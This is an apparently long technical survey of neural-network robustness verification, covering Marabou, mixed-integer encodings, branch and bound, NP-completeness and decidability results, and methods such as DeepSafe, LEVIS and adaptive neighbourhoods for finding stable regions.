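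Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used it on networks that detect faults in the reaction wheels that turn a satellite. Marabou can stop without a conclusion if time runs out or if the network contains activation functions it can only approximate. Each satellite network had one hidden layer of ten ReLU neurons, so it had at most 1,024 combinations of modes, and Marabou always reached a conclusion.

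Real classifiers usually have more than two classes, and then a counterexample is an input at which any of the other classes wins. Isac and colleagues show that a verifier can build such conditions into the network itself. For example, if y1 and y2 are two outputs, the expression

−max(0, −y1) − max(0, −y2)

is at least zero exactly when y1 and y2 both are. "Not" also needs only a small addition, and "or" follows from "and" and "not". The enlarged network has a single output, and its size grows only in proportion to the length of the conditions. The verifier then has just one question to answer, which is whether that output can reach zero or more.

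### Mixed-integer programming

A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Such variables can encode the modes of the neurons. Suppose that the sum z entering a neuron lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, describe an encoding that splits z into a positive part h, which is the neuron's output, and a negative part s:

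z = h − s, with h ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

h ≤ u(1 − d) and s ≤ −l·d, with d equal to 0 or 1

If d = 0, then s = 0 and h = z, so the neuron is on. If d = 1, then h = 0 and the neuron is off. The encoding requires finite values for l and u, which always exist when the inputs come from a ball.

If we let d take any value between 0 and 1, the four inequalities describe exactly the triangle from the previous section. Eliminating d from the two inequalities on the second line gives the triangle's upper edge, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). Tighter values of l and u shrink the triangle and leave less for the solver to search, so α,β-CROWN, which uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks, first computes these bounds with α-CROWN.

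The solver can minimise the margin directly instead of only looking for a counterexample. For the example at radius 0.7, it returns a minimum margin of 0.1, which certifies the ball and measures how close the class came to changing.

*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) describes SMT and mixed-integer methods as precise but impractical for large, deep networks with inputs such as images or video. This criticism applies mainly when a general-purpose solver handles the whole problem. The strongest current tools still use the case distinctions but rely mostly on the fast bounds from the previous section.

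### Branch and bound

The usual way to combine the two is branch and bound. The verifier first computes a lower bound on the margin over the whole region. If the bound is positive, the region is stable. If not, the verifier splits the region into two smaller cases and bounds the margin again in each. It discards every case with a positive bound and splits the others further. It also searches for counterexamples and stops if it finds one. If it discards every case, it has certified the region.

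There are two ways to split. The verifier can cut the range of one input coordinate in two, or it can pick an unstable neuron and treat "on" and "off" as separate cases. In the example, splitting on h2 is enough. If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, then h2 = 0 and the margin is h1 + 1.5, which is at least 1.5. If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, then h2 = x1 − x2. The neuron h1 is still unstable, but it is never less than x1 + x2, so the margin is at least

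(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 1.5 = 2·x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.1.

Both bounds are positive, which certifies the ball without any decision about h1.

The choice of split affects how much work remains:

| Split at radius 0.7 | Lower bounds on the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.043 | undecided |
| h2 on or off | 0.1 and 1.5 | certified |
| h1 on or off | −0.043 and 0.1 | first case needs another split |
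| x2 below or above 0 | 0.1 and 1.23 | certified |

Splitting on h1 first helps little because the looseness comes from the upper line for h2, which stays the same when h1 is on. The verifier must then also split on h2, which gives three cases instead of two. With thousands of neurons, a poor early choice can multiply the work many times over, because every later split happens inside the cases it created.

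Splitting on a neuron also adds a condition on the inputs, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0 when h1 is on. Ordinary bound propagation works on boxes and can't represent a slanted cut through one. In this case it would give a lower bound of only −0.1, and the value in the table takes the condition into account. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a cheap way of doing so. Because x1 + x2 is never negative in this case, subtracting β(x1 + x2) from a lower bound, for any β ≥ 0, leaves a valid lower bound. The unadjusted bound is approximately

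0.143·x1 + 1.857·x2 + 1.157,

and its minimum over the box lies at (0.3, −0.7), which violates the condition. With β = 0.143, the x1 term disappears and the minimum rises from −0.1 to −0.043. A verifier can tune β for every split neuron in the same way as it tunes the slopes α, without calling a linear-program solver.

Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them, but a photograph has far too many. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks, while CORA does both at once. Splitting on neurons is also guaranteed to end, because once every neuron has a fixed mode, the margin is linear and a linear program computes its minimum exactly. PyRAT's developers therefore describe their tool as complete for ReLU networks.

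The relaxed problem can also help find counterexamples. The verifier can run the real network at the input where the relaxed margin is lowest. At radius 0.7, the real margin there is 0.1, so this input is not a counterexample. At radius 0.8, the input is (0.8, −0.8), where h1 = 0 and h2 = 1.6. The real margin is −0.1, so the verifier has refuted stability before any splitting. Some tools search for counterexamples even earlier. NNV, for example, first tries a fixed number of sample inputs. If none of them is a counterexample, it encloses the network's outputs coarsely, then more tightly, and uses exact sets only if the earlier attempts fail.

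### NP-completeness

A counterexample is much easier to check than a certificate, because checking it takes only one run of the network, while a certificate may rest on a vast number of separate cases. Kaulen and colleagues report on a verification competition whose rules rely on this difference. If two tools disagree about a region, the organisers accept the claim of a violation if and only if the tool making it supplies a counterexample that works.

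Complexity theory describes this imbalance in terms of polynomial time, meaning a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a program can check in polynomial time. A question in NP is NP-complete if it is at least as hard as every other question in NP, so that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for all the others. Deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions and produces an output that meets others is NP-complete. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) explains that the opposite question, whether no such input exists, is complete for coNP, the corresponding class in which every "no" has a quickly checkable proof. Certifying stability means answering a question of this second kind.

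Katz and others gave the first proof of NP-completeness in the Reluplex paper. Sälzer and Lange accept the conclusion but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and others proposed guessing a counterexample and running the network on it. This works only if some counterexample has a short description, but a real number can have infinitely many digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the modes of the neurons, which takes one bit per neuron, and then use a linear program to check in polynomial time whether any input fits. By a standard theorem, a solvable linear program with rational coefficients has a solution with a short description, so whenever a counterexample exists, one with a short description does too.

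The other half of the argument shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has n variables that are true or false, and a list of clauses such as "X1 or not X2 or X3". The problem is to decide whether some assignment makes every clause true. The translation into a network uses one input xi for each variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. But a network's inputs can also take any value in between, so the translation must force each one to be 0 or 1. The original proof used small groups of neurons to do this, but they failed because they also accepted values in between.

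Sälzer and Lange repaired the construction and then simplified it to a network with a single hidden layer. Its output is

y = Σi [max(0, ½ − xi) + max(0, xi − ½)] − Σj max(0, 1 − tj).

The expression in square brackets is the distance of xi from ½. For inputs between 0 and 1, it reaches its highest value, ½, only if xi is 0 or 1. The number tj is the sum of three terms, one for each variable in clause j. The term is xi if the clause contains Xi and 1 − xi if it contains "not Xi". When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the penalty max(0, 1 − tj) is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. So y can reach n/2 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether y can reach n/2 would therefore be a fast method for 3-SAT.

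A small change turns this into a question of local robustness. Let the margin be

m = n/2 − y − ½,

and consider the l-infinity ball of radius ½ around the point where every input is ½. This ball contains all inputs between 0 and 1, and at its centre the margin is positive. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the margin there is −½ and the ball is not stable. If no assignment does, the margin is at least ½ everywhere. To see this, round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1. At least one clause is false at the rounded point and has a penalty of 1. Moving back to the original input can reduce this penalty, but the first sum in y falls by at least as much, assuming that the clause contains three different variables. The ball is therefore stable exactly when the formula has no solution.

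The general problem remains NP-hard even for shallow networks. Sälzer and Lange prove that it also remains NP-hard if every weight and constant is zero, one particular positive number or one particular negative number. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, however many inputs there are, because the number of combinations of modes is then limited too. The satellite networks with ten neurons are an example.

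NP-completeness describes the worst case. Classifiers are not trained to encode logic problems, and many neurons are stable in a small ball, so a verifier often finishes after checking far fewer than 2^n cases. But because the worst case is hard, a complete verifier still needs a time limit, and a better implementation alone is unlikely to change that.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

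NP-completeness rules out fast verification only if P differs from NP, meaning that some problem in NP has no polynomial-time algorithm. Most researchers expect this, but nobody has proved it. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems, but *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that they bring P versus NP no closer to being resolved.

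To estimate running time more precisely, researchers long relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) on formulas with n variables. The network above has 2n neurons for the variables and one for each clause, and a standard result lets us assume that the number of clauses is roughly proportional to n. Under the hypothesis, every complete verifier would therefore need time exponential in the number of neurons on some networks.

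That lower bound has now lost its support, because the hypothesis is false. As *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on Computational Complexity, reports, OpenAI found an algorithm for 3-SAT whose running time is, apart from a polynomial factor, 2 to a power of order

n · log log n / √(log n),

which grows more slowly than n. OpenAI also published a computer-checked proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another refutation, which an internal Claude model discovered and which also has a computer-checked proof.

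The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the bound above differs from trying every assignment only when the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Even in theory, a faster 3-SAT algorithm may not give a faster verifier. The reduction above turns formulas into networks, so a fast verifier would solve 3-SAT quickly, but using a 3-SAT algorithm for verification requires translating networks into formulas. Such a translation exists because verification is in NP, but the resulting formula may have many more variables than the network has neurons, and the small saving in the exponent may not make up for that growth.

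Verifying ReLU networks is still NP-complete, because that result does not depend on the hypothesis. But the argument that the worst case requires a number of steps exponential in the number of neurons no longer holds.

### Decidability for piecewise-linear networks

Verification with linear conditions is decidable for ReLU networks and for any other network whose activation functions are piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. The verifier solves a linear program for each combination of pieces, which takes exponential time but always finishes.

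The l2 ball needs a separate argument because linear inequalities can't describe its round boundary. In the example network, the ball of radius r around the origin is given by x1² + x2² ≤ r². By a theorem of Tarski, an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the phrases "for all" and "there exists". A ReLU can be expressed this way because "h = max(0, z)" means that h = z if z is positive and h = 0 otherwise. So can the l2 ball and any other region that polynomials can describe.

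The algorithm removes the phrases "for all" and "there exists" one by one, replacing each statement with an equivalent one without them. For example, "there exists an x with x² + bx + c = 0" is equivalent to b² − 4c ≥ 0. At the end, only a comparison of known numbers is left. General methods for doing this become extremely slow as the number of variables grows, so the theorem guarantees an answer but not a practical verifier.

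By Tarski's theorem, an algorithm can decide even whether a ball exactly touches the decision boundary. The l2 robust radius of the example network at the origin is the square root of 1.125, or about 1.06. A program given this radius only as a decimal expansion could never confirm that the ball of exactly this size touches the boundary. The algorithm can, because it works with the equation r² = 1.125. This doesn't contradict the earlier result that no algorithm can decide for all real inputs whether the margin is positive, because here the weights, the centre and the radius all have exact finite descriptions. Crook, Morgan and colleagues, in *A Computability Perspective on (Verified) Machine Learning*, work with inputs known only through approximations, so they use procedures that may run forever.

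### Smooth activation functions

Some networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. The sigmoid, σ(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1), rises gradually from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. Both involve the exponential function, which Tarski's theorem doesn't cover. A verifier can rewrite the condition y = σ(x) as

(e^x + 1) · y = e^x,

and treat tanh in the same way. Verification is therefore decidable if there is an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function.

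The question of whether such an algorithm exists is known as Tarski's exponential function problem. It has been open since the 1950s, and the 2026 lecture notes still list it as unsolved. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, the algorithm exists, and *Verisig* (2018) concludes that verification of sigmoid networks is then decidable too. Roughly, the conjecture is that exponentials are never equal by coincidence. More precisely, if numbers z1, …, zn satisfy no nontrivial linear equation with rational coefficients, then at least n of the numbers z1, …, zn, e^z1, …, e^zn together satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients.

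Coincidences matter here when there is a tie, meaning that the lowest margin of a sigmoid network on a closed ball is exactly zero. If the lowest margin is positive, a verifier that keeps splitting the ball and computing sharper bounds will eventually prove it. If it is negative, an increasingly fine search will eventually find a counterexample. Both searches can run forever only if it is exactly zero. To stop them, an algorithm would have to establish that a complicated expression containing exponentials equals zero, which numerical approximation can't do. If Schanuel's conjecture is true, every such equality has an algebraic explanation that an algorithm can find.

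Isac and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction. They consider networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common activation function called NLReLU, defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). If some algorithm could decide all verification queries about such networks, it would also solve Tarski's problem. The proof recovers the natural logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

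σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. The terms are ln x − ln(1 − x), then ln(1 − x) − ln(1 + x), and finally ln(1 + x), so everything except ln x cancels. A query can use an inverse function without computing it, by asking for a number a with σ(a) = x. Logarithms in turn yield multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b for positive a and b. Multiplication and logarithms together define the function exp(1/(1 + x²)), and Macintyre and Wilkie had already shown that an algorithm for statements about this function would be enough to solve Tarski's problem.

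For this combination of activation functions, finding a complete verifier is exactly as hard as solving Tarski's problem. The result is weaker for the networks people normally use because the proof requires NLReLU, and Isac and colleagues leave open whether NLReLU is necessary. The proof also allows inputs of any size, so it doesn't directly cover local robustness, which concerns a bounded ball. Verification is known to be easier for some smooth networks. Isac and colleagues credit earlier work with proving it decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

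### Answers up to a tolerance

Since only exact ties cause the difficulty, a verifier can avoid it by accepting a small error near zero. A δ-complete procedure does this with a tolerance δ > 0 that the user chooses. Applied to local robustness, it always halts with one of two answers:

- no input in the ball has a margin of zero or less;
- some input in the ball has a margin of at most δ.

The first answer is exact and can be used as a certificate. The second is approximate, because an input with a small positive margin is not a counterexample. If the lowest margin is above zero but at most δ, both answers are true and the procedure may return either.

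Interval bounds and input splitting are enough to build such a procedure for the example network. On a square of side w, each of the two sums varies by at most 2w, so the interval for the margin is at most 4w wide. We cut the ball into squares with sides of at most δ/4. If the lower bound is positive on every square, the first answer is correct. Otherwise some square has a lower bound of zero or less, so every margin in it is at most δ, and the second answer is correct.

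At the robust radius of 0.75, the lowest margin is exactly zero, and this procedure stops only because of the tolerance. Along the bottom edge of the ball, to the right of x1 = 0.75, interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −w on a square of side w. This bound is negative for every w, but no input has a negative margin, so an exact search by this method would never end. The δ-complete version returns the second answer once the squares are small enough. At radius 0.7 the lowest margin is 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.05 guarantees a certificate, but a tolerance of 0.2 doesn't.

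The same idea works for sigmoid and tanh because a program can bound them to any desired precision on a small enough box. *Verisig* reaches this conclusion by a different route, and neither route needs an unproved conjecture. The sigmoid satisfies the differential equation σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so a verifier can replace each neuron with a quantity that changes over time according to this equation. The network then becomes a hybrid system, a model that combines continuous motion with sudden jumps, and δ-complete methods for such systems already existed.

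Verification remains computationally hard even with a tolerance, however. Isac and colleagues cite a proof that finding a network's highest or lowest output to within a given error is NP-complete for ReLU, sigmoid and every other Lipschitz continuous activation function. The network built from a 3-SAT formula has a lowest margin of −½ if the formula has a solution and at least ½ if it doesn't, so a δ-complete procedure with any tolerance below ½ would still have to determine whether the formula has a solution.

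## Finding how far a stable region extends

A verifier normally checks only the radius its user supplies. To find how far a stable region extends, one can run the verifier on a series of radii or search directly for the nearest counterexample. Other methods use labelled data to estimate where the class should stay the same, which may differ from where the network's answer stays the same.

### Binary search on the radius

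A stable ball contains every smaller ball around the same centre, so those are stable too, and any counterexample in a ball is also in every larger one. A program can therefore keep one radius that it has certified and one at which it has found a counterexample, test the radius halfway between them, and replace one of the two with it, depending on the result. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes this binary search as a standard approach. Each test halves the gap, so ten tests narrow a gap of 1 to less than 0.001. For the example network at (1, 0), a search between 0 and 0.9 certifies 0.45 and 0.675, finds a counterexample at 0.7875 and then certifies 0.731. The robust radius of 0.75 lies between 0.731 and 0.7875.

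The search usually gets closer and closer to the robust radius without reaching it. Whether an algorithm can compute that radius for arbitrary real inputs is a separate question. *QVIP* (2022) applies the search to quantized networks, which use a limited set of numbers. The search can find the exact maximum radius for these networks because only finitely many radii are possible. For example, an image with pixel values from 0 to 255 allows 256 different l-infinity radii, and eight tests are enough to find the largest stable one.

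With an incomplete verifier, the program must treat "unknown" as a failure, so the result is only a lower bound on the robust radius. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (2020) calls this bound the approximate robustness radius. At (1, 0), the search approaches 0.375 with interval bounds and 0.683 with the triangle relaxation. A complete verifier that runs out of time also gives only a lower bound. An upper bound requires a counterexample, which an attack can often find.

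Radii close to the robust radius tend to be the hardest to test because the lowest margin is close to zero, and loose bounds can't determine its sign. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses a similar search to build its test problems, picking a separate radius between 0 and 16/255 for each image and checking how many cases the verifier has to examine.

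Elsaleh and colleagues save time by reusing conflicts, which are combinations of neuron modes that a solver has ruled out. A conflict found at one radius also holds at every smaller radius, because the smaller ball contains no new inputs. In the example, no counterexample at radius 0.8 has h2 off, so a later test at 0.7 can skip that case. Reusing conflicts at a larger radius would be unsound. No counterexample at radius 0.7 has h1 off, but at 0.8 the point (0.75, −0.8) is a counterexample with h1 off. On 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reuse cut the average time per image from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds. The number of images whose radius was determined to within 0.001 before the timeout rose from 160 to 185, leaving more than four fifths unfinished.

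Binary search is valid only because local robustness requires the same class on the whole ball. Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024) use a softer condition in *Persistent Classification*. They add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to an input and require the classifier to keep its answer with at least a chosen probability, such as 0.7. This condition deliberately ignores rare exceptions, and they estimate the probability by sampling, so the result is not a certificate. The condition can also fail at one σ and hold at a larger one. Suppose the inputs lie on a line, with class B at distances between 1 and 3 from the input and class A everywhere else. The answer then stays A with probability 0.52 at σ = 2 but 0.92 at σ = 20. Binary search can therefore miss the smallest σ at which the condition fails.

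### DeepSafe: candidate regions from clusters

Binary search needs a centre but doesn't identify which centres are worth testing. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to use a labelled dataset to find whole candidate regions. It used k-means, which divides points into k clusters around their average positions, with k equal to the number of classes. It then split any cluster that contained several labels, repeating this until every cluster had a single label.

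Each cluster then gives a candidate region, a ball around the cluster's average position. Gopinath and colleagues set the radius to the average distance of the cluster's points from the centre, rather than the largest, because the edge of a cluster may border another class. They ranked the clusters by density (the number of points divided by this radius) and verified the densest with Reluplex.

For each wrong class in turn, the verifier looks for an input in the ball at which that class scores at least as high as the cluster's label. If it finds none for any wrong class, the region is stable and the network's answer also agrees with the data. A partial result can also be useful, such as a proof that a network that reads traffic lights never mistakes green for red, even if it might mistake green for yellow.

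Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. The network turns five sensor readings into one of five steering advisories. About 2.7 million labelled inputs produced 7,100 clusters with more than one point. Of the 40 densest, Reluplex certified 18 completely and found counterexamples in six. For most of the others, it reached the 12-hour time limit on at least one wrong class. The results were much worse on handwritten digits, where every wrong class had a counterexample in eight of the ten densest clusters. In the other two, only the class with the lowest score had none.

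Each of the 18 certificates also covers only part of its candidate region. Gopinath and colleagues formed the ACAS Xu clusters with the l2 norm, but Reluplex can't represent a round ball, so they verified the l1 ball of the same radius r, in which the absolute changes to all coordinates add up to at most r. This ball lies inside the round one, so every counterexample in it belongs to the candidate region, but in five dimensions it fills only about 5% of the round ball's volume.

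### LEVIS: the nearest counterexample and a moving centre

Chehade, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LEVIS*, look for the largest stable ball around a centre c directly, by solving

minimise ‖x − c‖ subject to m(x) ≤ 0.

The solution is the nearest input at which the margin is zero or negative, and its distance from c is the robust radius. With several classes, one solves the problem for each rival class and keeps the smallest distance. A single optimisation replaces the binary search, although *QVIP* favours the binary search on the grounds that direct optimisation requires too much computation in general.

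Chehade and colleagues first express the ReLUs with mixed-integer constraints. For larger networks they use complementarity constraints. As in the mixed-integer encoding, the sum entering a neuron is z = h − s, with neither h nor s negative. Instead of a whole-number variable that forces one of them to zero, the program contains the condition

h · s ≤ 0.

In practice the product can be as large as 0.00001, which helps the solver converge. All variables are now continuous, so a general nonlinear solver can handle the problem quickly. But the solver may stop at a counterexample that isn't the nearest one, which makes the resulting ball too large.

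This can happen in the example network. From the centre (−0.5, 0), the nearest boundary point in the l-infinity norm is (0.5, −1), at distance 1. A solver that approaches the boundary with both neurons on can stop at (0.75, −0.75), at distance 1.25, because no boundary point with both neurons on is closer. The ball of radius 1.25 contains inputs of class B, such as (0.6, −1.2).

LEVIS has a second step that catches this error. At (0.75, −0.75) the sum entering h1 is zero, so h and s are both zero and the neuron's mode is undecided. The program solves a small mixed-integer problem with whole-number variables for the undecided neurons only, and keeps the modes of all the others. Here h1 can switch off, and the program finds (0.5, −1). The second step still misses the nearest counterexample if it requires a different mode in a neuron that the program keeps fixed. Chehade and colleagues claim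 a global optimum only when the fixed modes are right. They measured a gap from the optimum of 0.004 on digits and 0.0009 on CIFAR-10. Even a small gap can let a counterexample into the ball, so a sound verifier should check the ball before anyone treats it as certified.

In their paper, Chehade and colleagues cut the time per problem from 10.48 to 1.34 seconds on digits (a factor of 7.8) and from 17.47 to 5.96 seconds on CIFAR-10 (a factor of 2.9), compared with a mixed-integer program that already used bounds from CROWN. The abstract on the conference's website gives a larger reduction, of up to 17-fold. The digit network had only two hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the measurements are weak evidence about large networks.

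A ball centred on a training example may be small even when the stable region is large, because the example may lie close to the region's edge. LEVIS-α therefore moves the centre inwards. It finds the nearest boundary point, then boundary points on the opposite side and at right angles, and takes their average as the new centre. Suppose the stable region is a rectangle 10 wide and 4 high, and the search starts 2 from the left edge and 1 from the bottom. The boundary points are (2, 0), (2, 4), (0, 1) and (10, 1), and their average is (3.5, 1.5). Repeating the step increases the radius from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, and towards 2, where the ball touches the top and the bottom.

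Chehade and colleagues state a theorem that the balls converge to one that touches the boundary in at least two places, but their proof covers only convex regions. They acknowledge that the centre can jump back and forth forever between two parts of a region joined by a bottleneck, though they consider this rare in practice. A ball that touches the boundary in two places also isn't necessarily the largest that fits in the region. For example, a ball in a narrow corridor can touch both walls while a wider room next door would hold a larger one.

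LEVIS-β collects many balls instead of one. After finding a ball, it picks a direction and places the next centre just inside the ball's surface. If that point also lies in an earlier ball, it moves the point towards the first counterexample in the chosen direction. It has already computed where that counterexample lies, so every point before it is safe. When the balls become tiny, the search restarts from a random safe point.

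Chehade and colleagues tested both methods on a network that predicts the output of three generators from the demand at three points of a small power grid. This network isn't a classifier, but the requirement that its outputs stay within the generators' limits has the same mathematical form. Around the normal demand, the exact l-infinity radius was 16.24, and a bound from Lipschitz constants was 4.52. LEVIS-β found 52 balls with radii from 0.10 to 23.58 and a median of 0.42. The largest has about 180,000 times the volume of a ball of median radius. Most of the small balls lie near the boundary.

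For images, no such collection of balls can fill the stable region. Most of the balls found for digits had radii below 0.07. In 784 dimensions, shrinking a cube's width by 10% leaves less than 10^−35 of its volume, so nearly all of the space lies in the gaps between balls.

### Adaptive neighbourhoods

Morgan, Paiement and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Neighbourhoods for the Discovery of Adversarial Examples*, proposed regions that depend only on the training data, with each training point getting a ball of its own size. The ball should be small if points of another class are close or if the surrounding data are sparse. Morgan (2022), in *Strategies to use Prior Knowledge to Improve the Performance of Deep Learning*, explains that a class boundary in a sparse area may look simple only because nobody has collected the points that would reveal its real shape. According to the survey *It Is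 All About Data* (2023), several studies found that adversarial examples are common in sparse areas.

The method measures density at a point x by adding up a contribution from every training point of the same class, including x itself. A point at distance d contributes

1 / √(1 + (γd)²),

where γ determines how quickly the contribution falls with distance. All balls start with radius zero and grow in rounds. If a ball touches one of another class, it stops. Otherwise it grows by a step that depends on the density ρ and shrinks from round to round, and it stops once the step is negligible.

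Morgan intends balls to grow more slowly in sparse areas, but the thesis gives the step for round n as e^(−ρn), which is smaller where the density is higher. The step e^(−n/ρ) has the intended effect. The table uses this step, with γ = 1, for five points on a line.

| Point | Class | Density | Final radius | Why it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 2.20 | 1.74 | step negligible |
| 1 | A | 2.47 | 2.00 | step negligible |
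| 2 | A | 2.21 | 1.46 | touches the ball around 4 |
| 4 | B | 1.00 | 0.55 | touches the ball around 2 |
| 20 | A | 1.16 | 0.73 | step negligible |

The isolated point at 20 gets a small ball although no other class is near. With the printed step size, its radius would be 0.46, while the point at 1, in the middle of the dense group, would get a radius of only 0.09. The balls around 2 and 4 overlap by about 0.01 because the program detects contact only after a step has caused it. Smaller steps reduce the overlap, and the released adaptive-neighbourhoods API starts with a step of 0.0000001 by default.

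Morgan used the balls as limits for attacks on a small network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements. A one-step attack with a fixed radius of 0.1 lowered the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.97 to 0.93. With adaptive radii, the score fell to 0.78. Some of the adaptive radii exceeded 0.1, which made the attack stronger, and the result doesn't prove that the true label stays constant inside the balls. Training on adversarial examples from adaptive balls slightly raised the score on unaltered iris data. But on a harder task, finding solar radio bursts in images, the score on unaltered data was 0.57 with ordinary training, 0.42 after training with a fixed-radius attack and 0.36 with the adaptive version of that attack.

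### When data and network disagree

Adaptive neighbourhoods are computed from the data without using a network, and can suggest where the label ought to be constant. A verifier can prove where a given network's answer is constant, but the robust radius it finds does not depend on whether the dataset's labels are correct. DeepSafe combines the two approaches, taking its regions from the data and then testing the network on them.

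Suppose the data suggest that every point within l-infinity distance 1 of (1, 0) belongs to class A. The example network's robust radius there is 0.75, and the network assigns (1, −0.9) to class B. Either this point is an adversarial example or the region inferred from the data is too large. Analyzing the network cannot show which, so someone must determine the correct label. In the ACAS Xu study, Gopinath and colleagues asked the network's developers, who wanted counterexamples to have the same relative heading and aircraft speeds as nearby inputs that the network classified correctly. With this restriction, two of the six clusters no longer had counterexamples. Domain experts accepted those in the other four as real but minor errors at the border between two advisories.

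The network's region can also be larger than the one derived from the data. If a labelled example of class B lies at (1, −0.5), a region of class A derived from the data must end before that point. The network still answers A throughout the ball of radius 0.7, so the certificate is valid, but the ball contains a point that the network misclassifies. Without the labelled example, this error would go unnoticed. Gopinath and colleagues warn that the data and the network can even match across a whole region and both be wrong, if the training data don't represent the real inputs well enough.

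### Choosing a shape and a radius

The shape of a region limits how much of the true stable region it can cover. At (1, 0), the largest stable l-infinity ball is a square that extends 0.75 in every direction, because there is a class boundary 0.75 below the point. But every input with x2 above −0.75 belongs to class A, so a box with a separate width for each coordinate could extend any distance left, right and upwards.

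Elsaleh and colleagues explain a network's answer using a box in which some input features stay at their original values and all the others vary over their full range. They look for a small set of fixed features that guarantees the class. At (1, 0), fixing x2 is enough to guarantee the class. On 70 images of traffic signs, the smallest sets their program found within the time limit contained 844 features on average.

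Chehade and colleagues chose l-infinity balls for LEVIS because these are cubes, which leave smaller gaps than spheres when they overlap. The radii they report imply that the cube is the smallest of the three balls they compared for the power grid, although elsewhere in the paper they describe it as the largest. The radii are 16.24 for the l-infinity norm, 28.12 for l2 and 47.28 for l1, so the sphere has about 2.7 times the volume of the cube, and the l1 ball, an octahedron, has about 4.1 times. The best shape depends on the direction of the nearest counterexample.

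A polytope, a region with flat faces, can fit a ReLU network exactly. In the example, the inputs of class A with both neurons on are those with x1 ≥ |x2| and x2 > −0.75. Each combination of modes gives one polytope, so there can be very many. A single polytope usually can't replace them, because the whole region of a class need not be convex. The points (2, −0.7) and (−1, −2) both belong to class A, but the point halfway between them belongs to class B. Chehade and colleagues note that an earlier method encloses the whole region in a convex shape, so the shape may contain inputs that violate the property.

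Most evaluations nevertheless use balls of one fixed radius. This makes sense if the radius describes a known disturbance, such as sensor error, and it makes networks easy to compare, but it describes poorly where a class ends. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) found that the distance to the boundary varies widely between images in the same dataset. An average such as class stability would hide this variation. A fixed radius doesn't suit the training data either. In the table above, with a radius of 1 for every point, the balls around 2 and 4 would meet, the ball around 20 would extend further than the data support, and the ball around 1 would extend only half as far as the data allow. A radius of 0.55 would be small enough for all five points, but it would cover little more than a quarter of the neighbourhood around the point at 1.

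## Which questions about a classifier are computable

A binary search for the robust radius gets stuck if it tests a radius at which the ball exactly touches the decision boundary and the verifier can't decide that case. An algorithm that always decides such cases, like the one for ReLU networks, needs an exact description of the weights and the region, but measured inputs don't have exact descriptions. Crook and colleagues ask what a program can still compute from approximations alone. Their results cover neural networks, random forests, support vector machines and any other classifier that a program can evaluate, and they prove similar results about training procedures.

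### Real numbers as streams of approximations

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so no program can read all of it. Computable analysis instead gives the program an endless stream of fractions q0, q1, q2, … that approach the number x at a guaranteed rate:

|qk − x| < 2^−k for every k.

For example, q10 is within 0.001 of x, and q20 is within 0.000001. The program can read any distance into the stream, but it must base any answer on a finite part of it. An input with several coordinates is represented by a stream of points whose coordinates are fractions.

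Binary digits would be a poor substitute for approximations. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) describes how Alan Turing defined computable numbers by their binary digits in 1936 and switched to approximations in a correction a year later. If a stream of approximations begins 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, a program can't yet determine the number's first binary digit after the point. The digit is 1 if the number is slightly above one half and 0 if it is slightly below, and the program can't rule out either case however long the stream repeats 1/2.

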